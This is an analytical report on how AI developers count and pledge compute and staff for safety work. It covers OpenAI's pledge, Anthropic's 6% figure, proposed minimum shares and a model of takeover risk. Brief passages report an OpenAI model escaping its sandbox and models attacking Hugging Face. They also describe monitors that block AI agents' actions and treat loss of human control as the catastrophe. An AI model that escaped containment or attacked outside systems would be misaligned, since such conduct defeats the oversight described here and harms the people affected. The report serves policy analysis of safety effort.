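Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to raise the New Yorker investigation while questioning Altman, but the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. She had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC News reported. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict has little bearing on the compute pledge, because Musk sued over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit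 into a commercial company.

### OpenAI's safety spending since 2024

As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of the compute it has delivered under either the original wording of the pledge or the company-wide version. According to Tech Brew, Altman told Farrow and Marantz of the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could destroy humanity, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply is weak evidence about OpenAI's research budget, but it does suggest that the company was no longer eager to show reporters its work on superintelligence alignment.

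OpenAI has since put more resources into a different kind of safety work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

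Unlike the 20% pledged in 2023, this 20% is the extra compute needed to monitor models at work. If it means 20% on top of the monitored workload, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. It is also a share of compute in 2026, when OpenAI almost certainly has far more than it had secured in July 2023.

Because of that growth, monitoring could meet much of the company-wide version of the pledge. Suppose that OpenAI's capacity has doubled every year since 2023. The original wording could require at most a fifth of the 2023 compute for four years, which would equal 10% of what OpenAI uses in the fourth year. If OpenAI kept up this level of monitoring on 60% of its compute for that year, monitoring would account for the entire amount. OpenAI has not claimed this, and monitoring current models is very different from the research that Sutskever and Leike set out to do, but it would fall under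 Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company."

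## What developers disclose about compute spent on safety

Anthropic has reported that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development (R&D) in one week of July 2026. OpenAI has offered only assurances about its safety compute. Anthropic published the figure in a September post, along with measurements of how much of its R&D its Claude models do themselves and how well it oversees its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

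### What Anthropic counted

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of work that counted as safety. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. Evaluations are harder to classify because they test what a model can do as well as how it behaves. For example, a test of whether a model can break into computer systems also gives the developer a measure of how good the model has become at programming.

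Gan writes that the estimate relies on "best-effort labels for one week," which suggests Anthropic does not routinely sort its computing jobs by purpose. Gan also writes that AI labs do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

Business Today reported that Anthropic considers the 6% estimate conservative. The true share could be higher if, for example, some jobs had no label and Anthropic treated them as ordinary research. If the labels covered only 80% of the R&D compute and safety work was equally common in the rest, the true share would be 7.5%. The labels could also overstate the share, which would probably be lower than 6% under Dean and Larsen's stricter counting rule.

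A single week is a small sample, since training a large model can occupy a big part of a developer's chips for weeks and then stop. Suppose one training run used a third of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. If the run had ended a week earlier and its chips had gone to customers, the same safety work would have been 9% of R&D compute instead of 6%. Mint reported that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. A series would be much more useful than the first measurement because it would show whether the share rises or falls as the company grows.

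Anthropic also published a second share. Of the compute for R&D that AI agents drove, about 12% went to safety projects. If this compute is part of the R&D total, the two figures limit how large a part it can be. Let *a* be the agents' part of R&D compute and *r* the safety share of the remainder. Then

$$0.12a + r(1-a) = 0.06$$

If agents accounted for a quarter of the R&D compute, 4% of the remaining compute went to safety. If they accounted for half, none of the remaining compute did, so agents can't have accounted for much more than half.

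Infobae reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually takes less compute than training very large models. If the largest training runs fall outside the agent-driven category, safety will make up a larger share of the compute within it, whoever chooses the projects. The 12% therefore doesn't show that agents give safety higher priority than Anthropic's staff do.

### From R&D compute to all compute

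The 6% excludes compute used to serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with a pledge like OpenAI's, which was a share of all the compute the company had secured. Converting it to a share of total compute requires knowing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D.

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In passages Gan quotes, it calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can move capacity between research, model development, customers and internal use. It plans and assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides to divide the pool.

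This helps explain why the safety figure needed best-effort labels, but it is not a complete excuse. Anthropic's income statement has a separate line for the cost of serving paying customers, which came to $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure bill in the first half of 2026. A company could also add a line for safety by setting rules for what goes in it, even though the boundary is disputed.

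From these accounts Gan infers that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in that half-year went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. This includes compute for free users, which Tom's Hardware estimates at no more than $640 million, about 7% of the bill. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. Internal use presumably includes Claude's work for staff who are not researchers, so the R&D share could be below 66%. Gan also cites an estimate that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D in 2025.

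If *R* is the share of all compute that goes to R&D, safety's share of all compute is 0.06 × *R*. The last column of the table applies this to the bill for April to June 2026, which Gan gives as $5.56 billion, or about $428 million a week.

| R&D share of all compute | Where the share comes from | Safety share of all compute | Safety compute per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Estimate for 2025 | 3.6% | $15 million |
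| 66% | First half of 2026, without paying or free users | 4.0% | $17 million |
| 73% | First half of 2026, without paying users | 4.4% | $19 million |

Safety therefore took roughly 4% of Anthropic's compute, if the July week was typical. This estimate changes little with the assumed R&D share, so the labels are the larger source of doubt. If a third of the safety work was not labeled as safety, the estimate in the middle row would rise from 4% to 6%.

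The dollar figures are rougher, because they assume that Anthropic spent no more per week in July than in the spring and that safety researchers used chips of average cost. On the New Yorker's figures, OpenAI's Superalignment team received something like $10 million to $20 million of compute in its ten months, about as much as Anthropic's safety work seems to have used in a week. At $17 million a week, Anthropic would spend $1 billion on safety compute, the low end of the New Yorker's valuation of OpenAI's whole 20% pledge, in a little over a year.

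Some of the difference arises because Anthropic counted a broader range of work, and much of it comes from three years of industry growth. Capability research has grown too. On the same assumptions, the R&D compute that Anthropic did not label as safety cost about $265 million that week.

Press reports differ on whether Anthropic's safety share is a share of all its compute or only of its R&D compute. In the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring", which a reader would reasonably take to mean all of the company's compute. At 12% of all compute, safety spending would have been $1.07 billion in the first half of 2026, three times the $356 million for 6% of the R&D compute in the table's middle row. Infobae, Mint and Business Today all give the shares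 as parts of R&D compute, and Infobae's examples of safety work are mostly research, so these three reports are more likely to be right.

### Research, monitoring, security and moderation

Confusing research with monitoring matters because developers now spend heavily on safety work that is not research. Safety research produces knowledge that can also make later models safer. In Gan's model, this knowledge accumulates and lowers every later risk. Monitoring protects against the models running now, and a developer must repeat it for every new task. Security work keeps intruders away from a company's models and keeps the models inside the systems meant to contain them. Product moderation stops customers from using a model to do harm.

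All four are worth funding, but none can replace another. A developer that moved chips from alignment research to monitoring might be safer this year but know less about how to align its next model.

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents is large enough to affect its figures for compute spent on safety. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks each action before they take it. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reads the agents' records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further review. That is about 100,000 a week, which implies it reads 50 to 100 million records a week. About 50 of those 100,000 reach a person.

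If the 6% includes the compute used to run these monitors, less than 6% went to research. If it doesn't, Anthropic's total safety compute was more than 6% of its R&D compute. Infobae's examples don't include monitoring, which is weak evidence that the 6% excludes it. The compute used to filter customers' requests probably counts as part of serving customers, which would put it outside the 6% altogether.

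The 20% overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI's monitoring is not comparable to Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of R&D compute that appears to consist mostly of research and testing. The same developer could have both a 20% monitoring overhead and a 6% share, so the figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety.

Here is how much the choice of category can matter, with invented numbers. A developer uses 1,000 units of compute, 300 for customers and 700 for R&D:

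- Safety research takes 6% of the R&D compute, or 42 units.
- Agents use 200 units of the R&D compute, and monitoring them takes another 40 units of it.
- Filters against misuse take 15 of the 300 units for customers.

The developer could truthfully say that it spends 4.2% of its compute on safety research, 8.2% on safety research and monitoring, or 9.7% on safety. If it reported the first number one year and the last number the next, its safety share would seem to have more than doubled, even if it had done no extra research.

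### What outsiders can see at other developers

Outside estimates can give a developer's total compute but not the share spent on safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the compute used by five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Each estimate is a single figure that combines research, training and running models for users.

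Estimates of developers' total compute would be much more useful if developers published the share they spend on safety. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so each percentage point would equal about 17,000. With a published share, outsiders could estimate the amount spent on safety and check whether it rose or fell while the percentage stayed constant.

OpenAI has been more open about its progress in capability. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it published its internal measurements of base-model perplexity in autumn 2026. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards.

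The measurement is a limited guide to capability because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. thezvi also points out that the scores depend on how a developer splits text into pieces and which data it uses. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in a personal capacity that the measurement was still a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

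Perplexity gives no information about how much OpenAI spends on safety, but it does show that OpenAI will publish sensitive numbers when it sees a reason to. Pachocki acknowledged that the data gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The share of compute OpenAI spends on safety would arguably reveal less to competitors, so commercial secrecy is not a very good reason to withhold it.

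The share of compute spent on safety would become a better measure of safety effort, though still an incomplete one, if AI agents took over more of the work that people do now. Anthropic's main caveat about its 6% is that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. With agents doing more of the work, research that once needed a few experts and not many chips would need chips to run the agents. In a September 2026 post on automating research, OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Leike made the same bet in 2023, when he planned to turn compute into alignment.

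### Compute promises made in 2026

The main joint commitment of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no target for safety compute. Six AI and chip companies signed it in September, promising to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, with independent auditors assessing them and a board committee overseeing the results. Gan points out that the accord also does not settle whether compute for safety research should come from customers or capability research. A company could therefore comply in full while using a smaller share of its compute for safety.

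Anthropic's promises that month were about disclosure. It said it would give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor measurements like the ones in the post, presumably including the compute share. Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing frontier AI development. That may mean a larger share for safety, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for spending the time gained from a slowdown on safety research. But this is a forecast that depends on other companies, and Anthropic did not say what the new share would be.

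OpenAI's clearest change came in August, when it paused training and shifted resources towards safety after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. A pause can raise safety's share of the research compute still in use even if no chips are moved to safety work, so a higher percentage during those weeks would not by itself show that OpenAI was doing more safety research. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the chip-hours its safety researchers used before, during and after the pause.

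A figure like the 6% doesn't include the revenue a developer gives up when it delays or limits a release for safety. Anthropic told investors that it has held back releases and limited the first availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace. A developer could also report a high safety share and still release a model before its safety researchers had finished testing it.

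## Proposals for a minimum share of resources for safety

OpenAI chose its own 20%, and Anthropic's 6% measures what it was already doing. Since 2023, researchers have also proposed minimums for all frontier developers, ranging from 5% to a third, though the proposals calculate these shares from different totals.

### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

The call for a third that Gan cites first appeared in October 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the call a week before the international AI Safety Summit in the UK, and noted that its authors included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known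 prize. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Scientists from China, North America and Europe made almost the same request in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), near Oxford. In their statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. All four scientists who convened the meeting also co-wrote the paper, so the two documents are closer to one proposal than to two. A summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later meeting, lists independent audits and emergency preparedness but no minimum share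 of spending for safety.

The paper's one-third share covers bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against AI-enabled attacks as well as alignment. It is a share of money, so salaries count along with chips. Neither document has a start date or names anyone to check the spending.

The most detailed proposal since then is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the development of automated AI research. In one of the post's four options, the government would require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability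 research.

The 70% minimum would be enough by itself to slow capability research, and it would let companies keep earning money while they slow down. The 25% minimum would ensure that much of the compute taken from capability research goes to safety. Based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, the rule would roughly double the share of compute that serves customers, raise the safety share from about 4% to 25%, and cut nearly everything else.

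| Proposal | Safety minimum | Share of what | Left for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | A third | AI R&D budget | Up to two thirds of that budget |
| IDAIS, 2023 | A third | AI R&D spending | Up to two thirds of that spending |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25%, after starting at about 5% | All compute | At most 5% of compute |
| ptd, 2026 | 25% | All compute | Not specified |

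If R&D takes 60% to 73% of a developer's compute, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, a third of R&D compute is 20% to 24% of the total, which is close to a quarter of all compute. The proposals differ much more in how much capability research they allow. The 2023 proposals would let a developer spend two dollars on capability for each dollar on safety, while the 2026 proposal would require it to use at least five chips for safety for each one it used for capability.

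### Whether developers would raise the share themselves

The argument for a minimum begins with the claim that safety research gets too few resources. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, because it covers the whole field of AI and misses work that companies don't publish. Anthropic's 6% is more relevant, though it describes one company in one week. A small share also isn't necessarily too small, since there may be little useful safety work to do.

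A developer can often make a model more capable by training a bigger one on more chips. Bengio and colleagues' better argument is that this probably won't solve safety problems, such as models that produce false but convincing answers or behave unpredictably in new situations. If they are right, the industry's growth won't close the gap, because most of the new money buys more of what already improves capability.

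Developers might still spend more on safety as the risks become obvious. OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August 2026 after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic told investors that it had held back releases. But a developer that spends more on safety bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. A rival that spends less can also release its next model sooner. Bengio and colleagues describe a choice between creating unsafe systems and falling behind competitors willing to take more risks. A minimum that binds every developer would remove most of this disadvantage. The White House Accord does not remove it, because the agreement does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

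A US minimum would not bind Chinese developers, though. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped entirely, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. A US rule could therefore slow American companies to a limited extent without letting China catch up.

### What a larger share would buy

Bengio and colleagues don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They claim only that more R&D may lead to progress, since few people have worked on many of these problems.

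The practical objection is that there are too few safety researchers to use the money well. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and Leike had thought it might need much less than the 20%. A developer that had to raise safety from 6% to a third of its R&D in a year would probably hire people faster than it could train them, or run larger experiments than necessary.

The AI Futures Project's partial answer is that companies could meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would bring in researchers who don't work for a frontier developer. The project also recommends a pilot at 5% to 20% before a full requirement, which would give the field some time to grow. Some safety work, such as running AI monitors over other AI systems, uses many chips but few people.

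Compute would still have diminishing returns. In Gan's learning function, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and a fivefold increase from 5% to 25% speeds it up by about 60%. If nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, the same fivefold increase would speed it up by only 12%. Nobody has measured how much safety learning depends on dedicated compute, which is probably the most important number for deciding how high a minimum should be.

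### Keeping capability research out of the safety share

A minimum gives a developer a reason to relabel a project as safety research, count its compute toward the quota, and use the results to build a better model. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very hard for regulators to police, because the company knows far more about its own work than they do and because most research will mix safety and capabilities work.

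Its solution is to require publication instead of asking auditors to classify each project. By default, a developer would publish the results and code of everything it ran on the safety compute. If it did capability research there, it would pay for the chips and its competitors would get the benefit. Auditors would mainly have to check that the developer had published the work. The AI Futures Project credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea.

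Safety researchers often need to study a company's newest models and production code, which the company won't want to reveal. If the publication rule is too strict, they may switch to older or simpler systems, making their findings less relevant to the models that matter. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that would reveal how a model is built, and lets researchers ask outside auditors for more. The minimum share would start at around 5%, low enough that a developer would do little harm by wasting all of it on capability, and would rise only if the work seemed useful.

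Publication makes disguised capability research unprofitable, but it gives a reluctant company no reason to do good safety research. The company could meet its quota by repeatedly running the same uninformative test and publishing every result, so someone would still have to judge the quality of the research.

A developer could also get around a minimum share for safety by asking a friendly outside company to generate training data with its models and sell the data back, which would count as serving a customer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data.

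Genuine safety research can also advance capability. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute used for safety research would advance capability as much as an extra 5% used for capability research, in effect doubling the 5% that the rule leaves for it. The project also describes an alternative version of the rule in which auditors would estimate each company's gain from this spillover and adjust the minimum to match. This would be more precise, but it would bring back the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

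Even a rule that auditors could check would need a legal basis. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, though some of the government's options may need approval from Congress. A commenter on the project's post objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that the Supreme Court has recently read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly.

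### Where the numbers come from

None of the proposals derives its percentage. Bengio and colleagues say only that a third would be comparable to what companies spend on capability. The AI Futures Project offers 70% and 25% as examples. Rodriguez and Cox give a different example in their summary of an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours held with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Their example allots 80% of compute to customers and 20% to all R&D, with no separate figure for safety.

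A round number can still be useful, just as drivers know the speed limit even though nobody could prove it is exactly right. The AI Futures Project also sees a political advantage in a simple share. It applies equally to every frontier developer, so a government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked. If an official took a bribe to ignore a violation, others could spot the violation in the logs.

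The same group thinks a fixed share is worse than a well-run limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company posed, and the government would cap it. A company could meet the cap by using safer methods or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, neither of which a compute quota rewards. The drawback is that companies would press the assessors to find little risk, and the assessors would have no log file to cite as evidence.

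The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a trigger to a permanent quota. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers or to safety. This avoids reserving resources for safety that turn out not to be needed. But safety research takes time to produce results, and under this plan much of the extra compute and staff would arrive only after the danger had. Gan has built the most explicit model of this problem.

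### How Gan's model works

Gan models a single developer from the moment AI can fully automate coding to the moment it outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The developer begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If it never changes these shares, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The model then works as follows:

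1. **Compute.** The developer's total doubles every six months, so a constant safety share means a growing number of chips.
2. **Capability.** Research speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets, and better models speed it up further. If the developer halves the share for capability research, the period ends 4.1 months later.
3. **Knowledge.** Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, at the rate set by the learning function. The stock never shrinks in the main case.
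4. **Danger.** The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some danger builds up with every month that the developer runs a model of a given capability, and some comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slow. Knowledge reduces both.
5. **The regulator.** It picks the shares that make catastrophe least likely, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have had over the period and no capability arrives more than 12 months late.

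The danger in any month is

$$\lambda = (h + k \times \text{pace})\,e^{-S}$$

where *h* is the danger per month at the current capability, *k* is the danger per unit of capability gained, and "pace" is how fast capability is rising. Adding the danger over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8% under the 11.5% limit, while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe then drops to 57.7%.

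Spending the safety compute early works better. In the best schedule Gan found when the compute is taken from serving customers, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls in steps to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. This schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51% for the same total loss to customers. Knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

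If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same schedule lowers it to 14%. Both results reflect the same effect, which is that the schedule cuts the total danger, *H*, by about half. The final percentages differ because the starting probabilities do.

### Customers or capability research

The regulator could also take the extra safety compute from capability research. In Gan's main case, each point of compute moved this way removes about 25% more danger, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. This benefit outweighs the harm from longer exposure to existing models.

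But delay hurts customers, and how much depends on whether they can use the chips that the developer no longer needs for capability research once it has finished. If customers can use them all, their share jumps to 95%, and each month of delay keeps them waiting for a much better service. If customers can't use more than the 45% they began with, for example because the developer built the chips' data centres for training, they lose little by waiting.

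The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute into safety, starting from the constant 14.8% rule. Service costs are measured on Gan's service index, where the whole 11.5% allowance is 3.61.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Danger removed | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Service cost if customers can later use 95% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Service cost if customers can later use only 45% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
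| Danger removed per unit of cost, 95% case | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Danger removed per unit of cost, 45% case | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources cost the same when customers can use 63.5% of the compute after the developer finishes. Above that share, customers are the cheaper source. Below it, the regulator should slow capability research as well.

At the 11.5% limit, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. This option matters much more at a higher limit, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If the regulator accepted a 69% loss of service, the best schedule that also slowed capability research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 8.9 percentage points more than the best one that didn't, even if customers could use all the freed chips.

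The threshold depends on facts that are hard to establish. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the cheaper choice regardless of what customers can use later. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, because 73% of the company's compute spending did not go to paying customers. The evidence is less decisive than that figure suggests, since the share is around 62% after excluding free users and safety work, and some of that is Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below 64%.

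### What the risk figures depend on

Gan calls the drop from 75% to 51% a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, so it is not a forecast. Most of those judgments come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's post. That post gives a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under its proposed limit on risk, but it presents both figures "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain they are. The model therefore can't independently support the AI Futures Project's estimates.

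Gan also gives the 40% a new meaning, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its ordinary 5%, would lower the risk to that level. This assumption makes safety research very productive in the model, where a year of work at the 5% share reduces all later danger by almost two thirds. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the best customer-funded schedule would end at 58% instead of 51%. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying danger were unchanged, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it only to 96.8%.

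The main case also assumes that the danger ends when the developer finishes, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues at full strength afterwards, the same constant share leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

These assumptions help explain why Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project objects to a constant compute share because most of the extra time it provides comes early, when AI is less capable. The project would prefer to slow down late, when the risk is higher and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Where Gan's schedules slow capability research, they do so mostly at the start. In Gan's main case, a month of safety work adds the same amount of knowledge at any level of capability. For safety's share to grow relative to customers' over the period, safety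 research would have to become more than three times as productive. The AI Futures Project expects better AI to help, but doesn't say by how much.

Spillover has the largest effect on what a minimum share should be. The AI Futures Project's allocation is a good illustration, although Gan does not report on it. In Gan's equations, if a developer holds its capability research at a constant share *x*, the period lasts

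$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{\sqrt{x/0.5}}\right) \text{ months}$$

With *x* at 50%, this gives the original 18 months. With *x* at 5%, it gives 33 months if safety research does nothing to advance capability. That is a delay of 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit, the time a rival would need to catch up. If each point of safety compute instead advances capability a fifth as much as a point of capability research, which is Gan's figure for spillover and also what the AI Futures Project assumed for its 25%, the period lasts about 28 months. The delay is then 10 months, so the same minimum meets the limit.

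In Gan's test of rules that a regulator must fix in advance, not knowing about spillover also does more harm than any other uncertainty. At the 11.5% limit, the chosen rule gives safety 14.5% of compute, and spillover of this size raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1% to 58.7%. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could set a larger safety share and bring the probability down to about 53%. Learning whether safety research was weak or strong would hardly change the best rule.

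A regulator setting a minimum would benefit from finding out how much past safety work has helped build more capable models before arguing over whether the share should be a fifth or a third.

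## Counting safety staff

Anthropic's main caveat about its 6% compute figure was that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A second measure is safety headcount, the number of people a developer employs to work on safety, usually given as a share of all staff. None of the pledges described so far promises a number of safety staff, and developers seldom publish one, so outsiders have tried to count them. The broadest recent attempt, from March 2026, found 373 safety staff at four developers with more than 11,000 employees in total, or about 3.4%. That share depends heavily on which jobs count as safety.

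### How the same company can report 2% and 15%

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has 2,000 employees, 300 of whom have jobs someone could reasonably call safety work. The table adds one group at a time.

| Group | People | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 40 | 2% |
| Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities | 30 | 70 | 3.5% |
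| Security staff, who keep intruders out and models in | 90 | 160 | 8% |
| Policy staff, who work on rules for AI | 20 | 180 | 9% |
| Content moderators, who act on abusive use | 120 | 300 | 15% |

Larkfield could truthfully report that either 2% or 15% of its staff work on safety. Most of the difference comes from security and moderation, and a company selling a popular online service would need many of those people even if it had no worries about advanced AI. The 15% figure is therefore a poor measure of Larkfield's extra effort on safety.

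Contractors and part-time work complicate the count further. If the 120 moderators work for an outside firm, Larkfield has only 1,880 employees. Its broad share is then 9.6% if it leaves out the moderators, or 16% if it counts them as safety staff but not in the total. If 400 of its engineers spend a day a week fixing safety problems, that is equivalent to 80 full-time staff not counted in the table.

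In July 2023, OpenAI had about 20 people on its Superalignment team and, by Jan Leike's guess, more than a hundred aligning its products, so a count of its safety staff would depend heavily on whether it included the second group.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides safety work into four areas: security, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment, and policy. Even within one area, the jobs vary a lot. In July 2026 the company was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models, from nuclear weapons development to financial fraud, according to *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor. Stopping a chatbot from helping to build a nuclear weapon is work on catastrophic risk by almost any definition, but banks also hire people to prevent fraud.

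### The 2024 counts

In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April. He said that about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there were left. AGI safety meant techniques for preventing a future system of roughly human ability from causing a catastrophe, so the estimate leaves out people working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

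Kokotajlo's 16 were the people who remained from an original group, so they did not include anyone OpenAI had hired since. He had also left OpenAI four months earlier, so he was presumably relying partly on former colleagues. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI praised its safety record but did not dispute his numbers or offer others. His starting figure of 30 is at least plausible, since the Superalignment team alone had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it.

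The same month, Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on existential risk reported in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Asked in the comments for the team's size, a member replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one drew the boundary. The two increases combine to about 90%, so the team would have had 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

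This count was also narrow. It covered only the AGI alignment group and the frontier safety group, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. It excluded people working on present-day safety or on making models robust to attack, and a separate team that did safety training for Google's Gemini models. According to another reply in the comments, there was no sharp line between that team's work and the AGI safety team's.

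### Counts since 2025

Both figures are now two years old, and nobody seems to have replaced them with anything as specific. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated how many people work in the whole field. A reader objected that the estimate included Google DeepMind but left out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The author said that the estimates for organisations doing non-technical work relied on guesses about what fraction of their staff focused on AI safety.

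The figure of 373 comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Parmy Olson asked the firm to investigate after the developers declined to share staff numbers with her, according to her Bloomberg column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It counted 119 at Anthropic.

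Glass.ai used a wide definition of safety that included alignment, security and work to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, who are paid for reporting flaws and often don't work for the company. But it would have missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety. Olson called the result a rough approximation. The true number could be higher or lower than 373, but it is unlikely to be ten times higher.

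OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the numbers were too low but declined to provide better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic argued that it embeds safety across its key teams instead of keeping it in one function, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is a fair criticism of counting by job title, but it doesn't justify publishing no count, because Anthropic knows who its employees are and could state its own definition.

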